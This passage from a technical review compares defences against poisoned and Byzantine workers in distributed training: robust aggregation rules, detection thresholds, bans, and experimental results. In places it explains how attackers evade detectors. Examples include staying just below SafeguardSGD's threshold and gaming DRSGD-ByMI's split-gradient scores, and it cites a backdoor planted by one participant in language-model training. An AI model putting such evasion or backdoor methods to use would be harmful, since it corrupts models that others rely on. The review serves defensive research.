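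Peng and colleagues analysed training in which each worker sends its momentum, as Karimireddy and colleagues proposed. The average squared length of the gradient falls to a level of order α²A² with the plain mean and ρ²ξ² with a robust rule, where ρ describes how far the rule's output can be from the honest average. Like the bias in the simple model, neither level shrinks with further training.

The comparison therefore depends on whether A is much larger than ξ. If all the workers draw from the same data, ξ is close to zero and A is not, so the robust rules have the better guarantee. If each worker holds a single class of images, A and ξ are of the same order. An honest phone with only pictures of the digit 7 pushes the model towards always answering "7". Its updates already differ so much from those of other phones that the updates from a phone whose 7s are labelled 2 are hardly more unusual.

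The next table gives the remaining error when A is about equal to ξ. The FABA rule repeatedly discards the message furthest from the average of those left.

| Rule | Order of remaining error | At α = 0.1 | At α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | α²ξ² | 0.01ξ² | 0.09ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | α²ξ²/(1 − 2α)² | 0.016ξ² | 0.56ξ² |
| FABA | α²ξ²/(1 − 3α)² | 0.02ξ² | 9ξ² |
| Centered clipping | αξ² | 0.1ξ² | 0.3ξ² |

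The formulas omit constants and, for the trimmed mean, a factor that can be as large as the number of honest workers. The bound for the mean holds even if most workers are poisoned, because each can do only limited damage.

Peng and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order α² · min(A², ξ²), so when A is at most about ξ, no method can achieve an error of smaller order than the mean's. In a version of the proof with ten workers, nine have the same loss and one has a different loss. The odd one may be poisoned, or it may be an honest worker with unusual data while one of the nine is poisoned but looks normal. The server receives the same messages in both cases, but the honest workers' best model differs between them.

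This result covers any method that would treat the workers the same if they swapped names for the whole run. That includes methods that permanently exclude workers based on their records, which the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues doesn't cover. A longer record doesn't help, because the difference between the workers is real and steady.

### How the mean did in experiments

Peng and colleagues trained several models with ten workers, one of them poisoned. For softmax regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the plain mean was clearly the least accurate method when every worker had the same mixture of digits. It was the most accurate when each worker had only one digit, although every method then did much worse than training without an attack. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because if the poisoned worker holds all the 7s, removing it leaves the server with no correctly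 labelled 7s, so even perfect exclusion could not raise accuracy much beyond 90%.

For a small neural network, they varied how much the workers' data differed and the share of labels that the poisoned worker flipped. A setting of 5 gives workers fairly similar mixtures of digits, and lower settings make the mixtures differ more. LFighter, a defence against label flipping, sorts the gradients into two clusters and discards the one that looks poisoned. The accuracies are again in per cent.

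| Data setting | Labels flipped | Mean | Clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | All | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The paper's title overstates these results. When the poisoned worker flipped all its labels, the mean was best only at the most extreme setting, and at 0.1 it was 11 points behind LFighter. The mean's advantage was clearest when the worker flipped only some of its labels or none. With no false labels at the 0.01 setting, the trimmed mean was 14 points behind the mean because it discarded honest workers' extreme values.

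The two filters sometimes did better against a stronger attack. At a setting of 0.03, LFighter scored 83.1% when the poisoned worker flipped 80% of its labels and 94.0% when it flipped all of them. A likely explanation is that LFighter discards a cluster in every round and picks the right one only when the poisoned worker stands out, so against a weaker attack it discards honest workers instead. This result is the strongest experimental support for keeping every worker when the attack is weak, though it comes from one small network and one poisoned worker.

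### A poisoned worker can still pass on honest information

In a network without a server, removing a worker also removes its connections. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which each worker averages its model with those of its neighbours. How well a robust rule works there depends on the share of poisoned workers in each neighbourhood, which can be much higher than the share in the whole network. Only the overall share matters for a weighted mean whose weights give every worker the same total influence.

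One of their networks has nine honest workers in a line and a poisoned worker linked to all of them. A worker at either end of the line combines its own model with one from an honest neighbour and one from the poisoned worker. A third of the models it combines are therefore poisoned, compared with a tenth of the workers in the whole network.

In another network, the poisoned worker is the only link between two groups of honest workers. It faithfully passes each group's results to the other, along with some false information from its own labels, so if its neighbours ignore it, the groups can no longer learn from each other. When the workers' data differed greatly, several robust rules lost much of their accuracy on this network, and the weighted mean did best. When all workers had similar data, the split mattered little because each group could learn enough on its own.

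These results depend on the poisoned worker following the procedure. A saboteur in the same position could send anything to each group, and taking the mean would not remove the damage.

### Why false data do less harm than arbitrary gradients

False labels and arbitrary gradients can do similar damage to the loss on the training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) showed that the two attacks differ in how they affect the trained model's performance on new data. The paper measured stability, which is how much the loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. A stable method cannot depend heavily on any single example, so its performance on new data stays close to its performance on the training data.

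They studied a rule called SMEA, which averages the (1 − α)n gradients that agree best. For convex losses, poisoned data worsen its stability by an amount proportional to

α/(1 − α)

Arbitrary gradients worsen it by at least an amount proportional to

√(α/(1 − 2α))

when α is between a third and a half. At α = 0.4 these expressions are 0.67 and 1.41, and at 0.49 they are 0.96 and 4.95. For α below a third, nobody has proved a comparable gap. In a numerical test with 15 workers, Boudou and colleagues found that arbitrary gradients did more harm at every number of attackers from one to seven.

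The gap exists because a poisoned worker must choose its data before training starts and then send the real gradients of those data. A Byzantine worker can watch the whole run and change its behaviour as soon as it detects that one honest example is different.

Selecting gradients can itself make training unstable. Suppose three workers train a model with one parameter, and the rule averages the two closest gradients. If the workers send 0, −1 and 0.99, the rule averages 0 and 0.99 and gets about 0.5. If one of the first worker's fifty examples changes so that it sends −0.02 instead, the closest pair becomes −0.02 and −1, and the average becomes −0.51, which reverses the direction of the step. The mean of all three gradients barely changes, from −0.003 to −0.01.

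This supports using the plain mean when the server can be sure that workers send real gradients. Boudou and colleagues suggest enforcing this with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a worker prove that its gradient came from data it had committed to, without revealing the data. Such a proof would limit an arbitrary attacker to poisoning its data. However, as the figures for proofs of training showed, the proofs may take far more computation than the training itself.

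### Attacks that only look weak

The server's operator has to choose an aggregation rule before knowing how strong the attack will be, and the attacker decides the strength. Someone who can change the labels on a machine may also be able to change its software and make it send anything, and a single worker that can do that controls the plain mean completely. The break-even formula gives the better choice for a bias of a given size, but the bias may not stay that size.

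Capping every worker's influence would lose little of the benefit of keeping everyone. In the experiments with the small neural network, centered clipping was usually within two points of the plain mean, and never more than five below it, across all combinations of data and flipped labels. Clipping seems a better way to keep everyone than the plain mean, unless the trainer controls what the workers' software can send.

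Neither approach addresses what "weak" means. The experiments measure an attack's strength by the finished model's accuracy on ordinary test data, and the theory measures it by squared error or the length of the gradient. A model with a backdoor can score well on all these measures, because ordinary data do not contain the trigger that activates the backdoor. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Ghost in the Cloud* that a single participant in the geo-distributed training of a language model can plant a hidden trigger while leaving performance on ordinary tasks intact.

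A worker of this kind would look like a weak attacker or an honest worker, and a policy of keeping everyone would let it continue until the end of the run. Random audits might catch it, but not where the data are private, as they are in most of the cases that favour the mean. Unchanged accuracy is evidence that a worker has not damaged ordinary performance, but not a reason to trust the worker.

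## What happened to accuracy when attackers were and were not caught

An attacker that is never caught doesn't always harm the model, and a strong attack may do little harm because the server soon catches the workers sending it. In the SafeguardSGD experiments, four attackers that the server never caught lowered accuracy by zero to eight percentage points, depending on what they sent. BTARD's recomputation checks caught all the attackers, so its results depend on how much damage they did before they were caught.

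### The SafeguardSGD experiments

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes. Four of the ten workers were Byzantine. Each worker computed its gradients on ten images at a time, and each run made 140 passes over the data, or about 70,000 rounds. They tested each attack against each defence in three runs, with initial learning rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and reported the best test accuracy.

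ResNet-20 dates from 2015 and has only about 270,000 parameters, so the results may not carry over to current models. All the workers also drew from the same data, which is the easiest case for a method that compares workers with one another.

The baseline trains on only the gradients of the six honest workers, as if the server had excluded all four attackers before the first round. It reached 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.0% on CIFAR-100. The tables show SafeguardSGD with windows of one and six passes over the data. The first table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

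| Attack | Attackers caught | SafeguardSGD | Zeno | Krum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 91.8 | 33.4 | 21.5 | 22.0 |
| Sign flipping | 4 | 92.1 | 22.4 | 57.0 | 59.7 |
| Label flipping | 0 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 83.2 | 83.1 |
| Delayed gradients | 0 | 91.4 | 77.3 | 61.8 | 74.4 |
| Safeguard attack, factor 0.6 | 0 | 89.3 | 74.5 | 12.5 | 23.1 |
| Safeguard attack, factor 0.7 | 1, 2 and 4 in three runs | 92.1 | 33.4 | 15.2 | 20.0 |

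The second gives accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | Attackers caught | SafeguardSGD | Zeno | Krum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 68.0 | 10.9 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Sign flipping | 4 | 68.1 | 2.6 | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| Label flipping | 0 | 68.8 | 67.9 | 52.1 | 51.9 |
| Delayed gradients | 0 | 66.4 | 36.6 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| Safeguard attack, factor 0.6 | 0 | 60.0 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
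| Safeguard attack, factor 0.7 | 2 in each run | 64.9 | under 4 | under 4 | under 4 |

A simpler version of SafeguardSGD with a single window of three passes scored within one point of these figures, except against the 0.7 attack on CIFAR-100.

The comparison puts Krum and the geometric median at a disadvantage. Four attackers among ten workers are more than Krum's guarantee allows, although even with three, Krum reached only 22.4% accuracy against the variance attack on CIFAR-10. Krum also uses just one of the ten workers' gradients at each step, and in these experiments the geometric median did the same. Both rules therefore based each step on a single batch of ten images, while SafeguardSGD averaged between six and ten batches.

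Robust aggregation rules can lose accuracy even when no worker is malicious. In *dSTAR*, Yan, Chaudhari and Kleinrock (2024) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and no attack. Krum reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 94.3% for the plain mean. Krum's accuracy of 83% under label flipping may be low mostly because it uses only one gradient at a time. The coordinate-wise median, which the tables leave out, scored between 21% and 32% on CIFAR-10 under every attack. Gorbunov and colleagues found in their experiments that it failed to converge even without an attack.

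### Attacks that gave the workers away

Under the variance and sign-flipping attacks, SafeguardSGD caught all four attackers within about 150 rounds, or 0.2% of the run. At round 150 of one sign-flipping run, every honest worker's sum was within 6.9 of the median worker's, while the attackers' sums were more than 11 away. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also tried the variance attack with 24 attackers among 50 workers and a larger shift, of about 1.5 standard deviations, and got a similar result.

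Once SafeguardSGD had excluded the attackers, the server trained with the same six honest workers as the baseline. Across both attacks and both versions of SafeguardSGD, accuracy was between 91.8% and 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and between 68.0% and 68.3% on CIFAR-100. These runs should differ from the baseline almost entirely by chance, which suggests that gaps of up to about 0.4 points elsewhere in the tables mean little.

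Measuring the benefit of excluding attackers requires knowing how accurate the model would be if the server kept them and averaged all workers' updates. Allen-Zhu and colleagues reported this baseline only for sign flipping, where it was 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and 38.3% on CIFAR-100. Excluding the attackers therefore raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100, the harder task.

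The comparison with an undefended mean is missing for the variance attack. The low scores of Krum and the medians are a poor substitute, because Baruch and colleagues found that this attack harms median-based rules more than an undefended mean. Catching the attackers may therefore have improved accuracy by much less than the 58 points that separate SafeguardSGD from Zeno.

The plain mean's 81.4% under sign flipping is also far better than Krum and the geometric median managed. Krum reached only 70.9% even with one fewer attacker. Noise is a likely reason. Suppose each attacker reverses its own stochastic gradient, and the noise in one gradient has variance σ². With six honest workers and four attackers, the mean of all ten gradients is 0.2g on average, where g is the true gradient, and its noise has variance σ²/10. If Krum cannot tell the workers apart and in effect picks one at random, its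 choice is also 0.2g on average, so it has the same bias as the mean, but its noise variance is at least σ², ten times as large.

Zeno did even worse, at 22.4%. Allen-Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its small test batch, since ten images are too few to show whether a gradient has the wrong sign. Batch size probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Six gradients chosen at random would average 0.2g, the same as all ten, with about two-thirds more noise, so random choice should not have lowered accuracy by nearly 60 points. Zeno may have picked the reversed gradients more often than the honest ones.

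### Missed attackers that did little harm

SafeguardSGD caught no attackers under label flipping, and its accuracy was 0.7 points above the baseline on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 points above it on CIFAR-100. The single-window version was 1.4 points above the baseline on CIFAR-100.

Averaging all ten gradients in this case amounts to training on data in which 40% of the labels are wrong. For a picture of an aeroplane, six workers push the model towards "aeroplane" and four towards "truck". The model that fits such data best gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and the false one 0.4. Test accuracy can stay high because it counts only the most probable class. The model's confidence would still be badly wrong, but these experiments didn't measure it. If more than half the workers flipped labels, the model's answers would be wrong too.

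Allen-Zhu and colleagues explain the gain over the baseline by comparing the attack to label smoothing, a standard technique that improves accuracy by making the training labels less certain. But label smoothing normally spreads a small probability over all the classes, whereas the attackers always named the same wrong class. A simpler possibility is that SafeguardSGD averaged ten workers' gradients while the baseline averaged six. A run with ten honest workers would help separate the two explanations, but they did not report one. Without that run, "no loss" means only no loss compared with excluding four workers, and the attack may still have reduced accuracy compared with having ten honest workers.

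Zeno matched the baseline on both datasets even though it was in effect averaging six workers at random, which supports the view that this attack is weak.

It is less clear why the label flippers' records never stood out. Their gradients should differ steadily from honest ones, and a running sum is designed to detect a steady difference. Allen-Zhu and colleagues report that the server missed the label flippers, but they don't report how far apart the sums were.

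SafeguardSGD also caught none of the workers that sent delayed gradients. These gradients were 1,000 rounds old (two passes over the data) and contained only the noise found in any honest worker's gradient, so an attacker's sum could differ from the others only by as much as the true gradient had changed in the meantime. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most 0.3 points, which could be chance.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from a baseline of 68.0% to 66.4%, or to 67.0% with a single window. This drop of 1.0 to 1.6 points is larger than the variation between the runs in which the server caught every attacker, although Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe the result as matching the baseline. The harm seems small but real, and it appears only on the harder task.

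Zeno lost much more accuracy because it averaged only six gradients and was slightly more likely to select any given delayed gradient (63%) than any given honest one (58%). On average, about two and a half of the six were out of date.

### A milder attack that did more harm

In the safeguard attack, the four attackers sent the gradient reversed and scaled down. At a factor of 0.6, they never crossed the threshold, so all four stayed for the whole run. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8 points on CIFAR-100. At 0.7, each false gradient did more harm, but the server sometimes caught the attackers, and the final model was more accurate than at 0.6.

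On CIFAR-10, the server caught one, two and four attackers in the three runs with two windows, and one, two and three in the runs with a single window. On CIFAR-100, it caught two attackers in every run with two windows, but with a single window it caught one in one run and none in the other two. Accuracy in those single-window runs was 59.8%, no better than under the milder attack.

Excluding two of the four attackers can outweigh a stronger attack by the other two. With all four included and a factor of 0.6, the mean gradient is (6 − 4 × 0.6)/10 = 0.36 times its full length. With two excluded and a factor of 0.7, it is (6 − 2 × 0.7)/8 = 0.575 times its full length. The trainer can compensate for short steps by raising the learning rate, but this also magnifies the noise. The table gives the variance of the noise after scaling the mean gradient back to full length, assuming that each attacker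 reverses and shortens its own stochastic gradient.

| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Noise at full step length | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −g, plain mean | no exclusion | 2.5σ² | 38.3 |
| −0.6g | 0 | 0.57σ² | 60.0 |
| −0.7g | 2 | 0.33σ² | 64.9 |
| −g | 4 | 0.17σ² | 68.1 |

Six honest workers alone would give a noise variance of 0.17σ². Under the 0.6 attack, the server had ten workers, but the noise variance was higher than two honest workers alone would give. Accuracy fell as the noise rose across all four rows, though four points cannot establish a rule.

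Among the attacks designed around SafeguardSGD's threshold, the weakest did the most damage. An attacker that knows the threshold has a strong incentive to stay just below it. Lowering the threshold would catch the attack with a factor of 0.6, but the attacker could reduce the factor again.

The figures for the 0.7 attack probably overstate how well the defence works. They come from the best of three runs, and the number of attackers caught varied with the learning rate and by chance. A trainer who made only one run might have caught only one attacker and left three active.

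Missed attackers can also reduce accuracy by far more than eight points. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested ByzantineSGD, the version for convex problems, on the same kind of network. Four attackers multiplied their gradients by −5 for five passes over the data and behaved honestly the rest of the time, so their totals stayed within the range of an honest worker and the server could not identify them. An attack early in training made the model's weights diverge within a single pass, while a late one reduced accuracy to 11%, and it never recovered above 40%.

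### What BTARD's bans achieved

BTARD recomputes gradients, so it also caught the kinds of attacker that SafeguardSGD missed. Gorbunov and colleagues tested it by training ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with sixteen workers, seven of them Byzantine. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then sent false gradients in every step until the other workers banned them.

The attacks included label flipping, gradients delayed by 1,000 steps, inner-product manipulation with factors of 0.1 and 0.6, and the variance attack. In two others, the Byzantine workers sent either their reversed gradients or a vector in a shared random direction, both multiplied by 1,000. The honest workers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps.

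How far accuracy fell in the meantime depended on the clipping cap. Gorbunov and colleagues tried a strong cap, which shortened almost half of the vectors in normal training, and a weak one, which shortened almost none. The very large gradients did the most damage under the weak cap. Under the strong cap, one validator per step was enough to recover from every attack except the variance attack, which needed two. A strong cap makes clipping behave more like the geometric median, which ignores the size of an outlier but can be skewed by a cluster of false values close to the honest ones.

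With two validators and the strong cap, the model quickly regained the accuracy it had before each attack. Gorbunov and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and followed accuracy for at least 2,000 steps after the last ban. Full runs lasted 25,000 steps, so the results are more direct evidence of recovery from an attack than of the finished model's quality.

The other defences tested, including centered clipping on a trusted server without bans, failed against most of the attacks. In this test, 44% of workers were Byzantine, far above the 10% maximum that the guarantee for centered clipping covers. The result is good evidence for bans when attackers are numerous, but weaker evidence about runs in which one worker in twenty is Byzantine.

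Starting the attack at step 10,000 made little difference to the results. With three attackers instead of seven, the effects were much smaller, and one validator was enough whichever cap the workers used. The same was true when seven attackers sent false gradients only in every tenth step. They stayed in the run about ten times as long, but the model had time to recover between attacks and its accuracy never fell as far.

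When nobody attacked, the protocol had little effect on accuracy. After 25,000 steps, the strong cap left the model 0.6 points less accurate than ordinary averaging did, and the weak cap left it 0.1 points more accurate. To reach this accuracy, the workers had to repeat the clipping calculation until the result stopped changing, for up to 50 passes. Stopping earlier lowered the final accuracy.

Gorbunov and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, a language model from 2019 with about 18 million parameters, on sixteen machines. Without attackers, the training loss was at most 1.3% higher than with ordinary averaging. With seven attackers and one validator, some attacks raised the loss sharply, but it then fell again much faster than it had the first time. The strong cap again made recovery faster.

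In a larger test with 64 machines, 31 of them Byzantine, four validators per step were enough to ban every attacker in 100 to 150 steps. The loss returned to its original course after about 150 steps. Gorbunov and colleagues had the resources to test each of two attacks only once at this size.

The language model experiments left out the variance attack and inner-product manipulation because the attackers would have needed an extra exchange of gradients in every step, which is hard to do efficiently on separate machines. The only attack that required a second validator in the image experiments was therefore not tested on the language model. Recovery in the image experiments depended on catching attackers before a subtle bias built up, and a larger model might need more or fewer checks to do this.

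### Missed attackers in larger language models

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) compared whether attackers were caught with how well the final model performed, using models of up to four billion parameters. In the training it studied, each worker holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the workers that hold the next ones. Trusted machines between the layers compare each message with a running average of earlier messages. They usually ban a worker after five suspicious messages, or immediately if a message is extremely far from the average.

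The main experiments trained a language model with 600 million parameters for 5,000 steps on 128 workers. Workers were grouped by the layers they held, and a quarter of each group was malicious, though only a quarter of the malicious workers attacked at any one time. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82. The table shows some of the attacks on the gradients that workers pass back through the layers.

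| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Final loss | Final loss without detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 100% | 3.818 | 9.595 |
| Gradients 100 steps old | 100% | 3.826 | 10.157 |
| Zeros | 100% | 3.829 | 3.942 |
| Noise within the normal range | 79% | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| Gradients with every sign reversed | 0% | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs reversed | 0% | 3.990 | 3.982 |

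The pattern is the same as with SafeguardSGD. When attacks were strong enough to ruin the model, the attackers were caught, and the model finished about as accurate as it would have been without an attack. Undetected attacks did more harm than strong attacks that the server caught, but much less than a strong attack would have done undetected. The noise attack falls between the caught and uncaught cases. The verifiers took more than 200 steps on average to ban the workers behind it and missed a fifth of them.

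Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that undetected attackers have little effect on training, though this depends on what counts as little. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the next token, roughly a word or part of a word. A rise from 3.82 to 3.99 means that this probability is typically about 16% lower. When the researchers repeated two other attacks with five random seeds each, the loss varied by less than 0.01, so a rise of 0.17 is unlikely to be chance.

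It is hard to predict how much harm an attack will do from how mild it looks. Reversing a random 1% of the signs raised the loss more than reversing all of them, though Dolatabadi and colleagues ran each attack only once. With a larger model of 1.2 billion parameters, they missed every worker that added noise to its outputs. The missed attackers did little harm in that case, as the loss was 3.738, compared with 3.723 and 3.727 for two attacks in which they caught every attacker.

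These results don't transfer directly to workers that each compute a full gradient. The method relies on trusted machines that see every message, on honest workers at both ends of the model, and on 1,000 steps of training without attackers before detection begins.

### Catching attackers when a robust rule is already in place

The gain from catching attackers also depends on the alternative. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared the same robust rules with and without removal of attackers, in a network of 150 workers with no server. A fifth of the workers were Byzantine, and the honest workers all had similar data. The model was LeNet, a small neural network from the 1990s, trained to recognise handwritten digits.

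In the version with removal, the workers used a robust rule for the first 30 or 100 of 500 rounds. Each honest worker then tested its neighbours once, excluded those that failed, and from then on took a plain weighted average of the remaining models. The test caught every attacker in all the runs below. Accuracy is given in per cent for the honest workers' averaged model. IOS and BALANCE are robust rules that discard or down-weight neighbours whose models are too far away.

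| Attack | IOS alone | IOS, then removal | BALANCE alone | BALANCE, then removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training images | 95.2 | 97.4 | 86.5 | 97.1 |
| Random gradients | 76.3 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| Inner-product manipulation | 10.9 | 97.4 | 97.2 | 97.3 |

Against inner-product manipulation, removal raised accuracy by 86 points when added to IOS and by 0.1 points when added to BALANCE, although it caught the same share of attackers in both cases. Zhang and colleagues say IOS performed poorly because it requires the exact number of Byzantine neighbours each worker has. BALANCE performed well without removal against two of the attacks, but its accuracy fell by more than ten points when attackers used corrupted images. With removal, accuracy was nearly the same whichever rule the workers started with, which helps a trainer who cannot tell in advance which rule will suit the attack.

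In some further tests with other shares of Byzantine workers, this system missed some attackers, and accuracy fell substantially. The design makes this likely, because the workers test one another only once and then use a plain average. An attacker that passes the test faces no further check and no limit on its influence. SafeguardSGD also averages without limiting any worker's influence, but it repeats its check in every round.

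Mild attacks again escaped detection more often. In a separate test on linear regression, Zhang and colleagues varied how much the attackers' data differed from honest data. When the difference was large, the workers caught nearly every attacker and the final loss was within 0.0001 of the best possible. They missed more attackers when the difference was small, and their final model was further from the best one.

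### Detection scores can mislead

Several papers on federated learning report detection accuracy, the share of workers that the server classifies correctly. This figure can be high even when the server misses many attackers. In one test in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), a tenth of the workers were malicious, and the server caught 70% of them with a detection accuracy of 94%. Flagging no workers at all would have given a detection accuracy of 90%.

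Detection accuracy can be low even when the model remains accurate. *FLAegis* (2025) first removes suspicious workers, then combines the remaining workers' updates using a robust rule. Against two attacks that keep false updates within the range of honest ones, its detection was almost perfect when more than 20% of the workers were malicious. When only 10% were malicious, detection accuracy fell to about 79%, below the 90% it would have scored by accusing nobody. The model's accuracy stayed steady because the robust rule made up for the detection mistakes.

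## How often honest workers are removed by mistake

The server tests each honest worker in every round, so a test that is rarely wrong in one round can still remove most honest workers over a long run. The error rate also depends on how much the workers' data differ. In experiments where workers held different mixtures of data, one well-known detector flagged up to 48% of them per round when there were no attackers.

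### One round and a whole run

Suppose 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine, and a test catches 95% of attackers but also flags 5% of honest workers. If the server runs the test once, it removes 9.5 attackers and 4.5 honest workers on average. Almost a third of the removed workers are honest, but the test is still worth running because fewer than one in 150 of the remaining workers is Byzantine.

Repeating the test spoils the trade. The table assumes that errors are independent from round to round and that every removal is permanent.

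| Rounds | Attackers left | Honest workers left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 85.5 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 81.2 |
| 5 | almost none | 69.6 |
| 20 | almost none | 32.3 |

After 20 rounds the server has lost about 64% of its honest workers, most of them after the attackers had gone.

A looser threshold avoids this but lets attackers deviate more without being removed. SafeguardSGD's experiments lasted about 70,000 rounds. To keep the chance of removing even one of 90 honest workers in that time below 1%, the false-alarm rate can be at most about one in 630 million per test. If errors are normally distributed, this requires raising the threshold from two standard deviations to six. In the earlier running-sum example, a worker with a bias of 0.3 would then last 400 rounds instead of 44.

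Assuming that mistaken removals are independent across rounds overstates the risk for a running sum, because the sums in rounds 100 and 101 share all but one of their terms. Honest workers cross the threshold less often than that assumption predicts, but the risk keeps growing. In an endless run, a sum of random errors eventually crosses any fixed multiple of √t. SafeguardSGD's guarantee that it keeps honest workers therefore requires a threshold that rises slowly with the number of workers and rounds.

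The server can also test less often. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) describes a server that first compares each worker's model with earlier ones and runs a full test only if something looks suspicious. The full test discards models using a three-standard-deviation rule. If honest scores were normally distributed and the rule discarded only models with high scores, running the test every round with 90 honest workers would discard an honest model about once every eight rounds. Skipping the test when the first check finds nothing suspicious avoids many of these mistakes, but it also means the full test can't catch attacks that the first check misses.

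### Limiting the honest share of those removed

The noise level in honest gradients is rarely known, so it is hard to choose a threshold with a given false-alarm rate. DRSGD-ByMI (Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) instead controls the share of honest workers among those removed. It is the system that combined robust rules with removal in the handwritten-digit tests described above. It has no server, so each worker chooses which neighbours to exclude.

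1. In the warm-up, each worker sets aside part of its data and trains on the rest with a robust rule, until the honest workers' models nearly agree.
2. Each worker splits the reserved data into two halves, computes a gradient on each half and sends both gradients to its neighbours.
3. Each worker uses the first-half gradients to make a robust estimate of the honest average. It subtracts this estimate from both of a neighbour's gradients, and the neighbour's score is the inner product of the two differences.
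4. Each worker picks a threshold r and cuts the incoming link from every neighbour that scores r or more.
5. The workers train on the remaining links with plain weighted averages. Because some links now run in only one direction, each worker also rescales its gradient steps so that well-connected workers don't count for too much.

The scores separate noise from bias by multiplying two errors, one from each half of a neighbour's data. Suppose the honest average gradient is 1 and an honest neighbour sends 1.2 and 0.9. Its score is 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02. Because the two errors come from different data, their product is about as likely to be negative as positive. A neighbour whose false data shift its gradient by 0.5 might send 1.6 and 1.4, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The shift appears in both gradients and makes the score positive.

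The threshold relies on the symmetry of honest scores. Because honest neighbours are as likely to score below −r as above r, the number below −r is an estimate of how many honest neighbours are above r. The worker therefore chooses the smallest r for which

(number of neighbours scoring −r or less) / (number scoring r or more) ≤ φ

where φ is the target for the honest share. Suppose that 14 neighbours score at least 1 and four score −1 or less. The ratio is 0.29, which is too high for a target of 0.2. If 11 score at least 2 and two score −2 or less, the ratio is 0.18, so r = 2 is acceptable. The worker removes 11 neighbours and expects about two of them to be honest.

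Zhang and colleagues measure mistaken removals by the false discovery proportion, the share of removed neighbours that are honest. They also measure the probability of sure detection, the chance that a worker removes all its Byzantine neighbours. They proved that, with enough reserved data, sure detection is very likely and the false discovery proportion stays close to φ or below it. The guarantee on the false discovery proportion requires many Byzantine neighbours. If there are few, the theorem instead limits false removals to 2(ln n)³. For the 150 workers in their experiments, this limit is about 252, more than the whole network, so it is informative only for much larger networks.

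If every honest worker catches all its Byzantine neighbours and the honest workers can still reach one another, the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is of order

1/√((1 − α)nT)

This is the rate for (1 − α)n honest workers with no attackers. If a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, training takes 25% more rounds than if all n were honest. The lower bound that Alistarh and colleagues proved does not apply here because the result assumes the attackers' gradients differ from honest ones by clearly more than the noise.

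It also assumes that Byzantine workers compute true gradients on false data. A worker that can send anything could add 0.5 to its first gradient and subtract 0.5 from its second. Its score would be −0.25, so it would pass. It would also increase the number of negative scores, which raises the threshold and protects other attackers.

In the experiments, each pair of workers was linked with probability one half, and the target φ was 20%. With a fifth of the workers Byzantine, the tables show measured shares above 20% in five of 18 combinations of dataset, attack and warm-up rule, including one of 39.9%, although Zhang and colleagues describe the shares as below 20%. The next table gives some of the results on handwritten digits, in per cent. UBAR is another robust rule for the warm-up.

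| Attack and warm-up rule | Byzantine workers | Honest share of those removed | Sure detection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images, IOS | 20 | 39.9 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Corrupted images, IOS | 30 | 42.8 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Inner-product manipulation, BALANCE | 10 | 16.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Inner-product manipulation, UBAR | 10 | 24.0 | 99.7 | 78.9 |
| Inner-product manipulation, IOS | 10 | 19.6 | 99.9 | 78.8 |

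False removals did almost no harm here. A typical worker had about 60 honest and 15 Byzantine neighbours, so a share of 39.9% means the worker cut about ten honest links and kept 50. All the honest workers had similar data, and the remaining links were enough to spread what they learned.

Missing an attacker reduced accuracy far more than removing honest workers did. With a tenth of the workers Byzantine, five runs contain 675 honest workers, so a sure-detection rate of 99.9% corresponds to one worker missing an attacker in one run. The accuracy of 78.8% is close to the average of four runs at 96% and one at 10%, the level of guessing. If honest workers are interchangeable and the system doesn't limit the influence of the remaining workers, a strict threshold is the better choice.

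### When honest workers' data differ

The symmetry behind these scores fails when honest workers' data come from different distributions. If a phone's photographs shift its gradient by 0.3, the shift appears in both halves, so the phone's score tends to be positive, like an attacker's. Zhang and colleagues assume that all honest workers draw from one distribution and leave other cases to future work.

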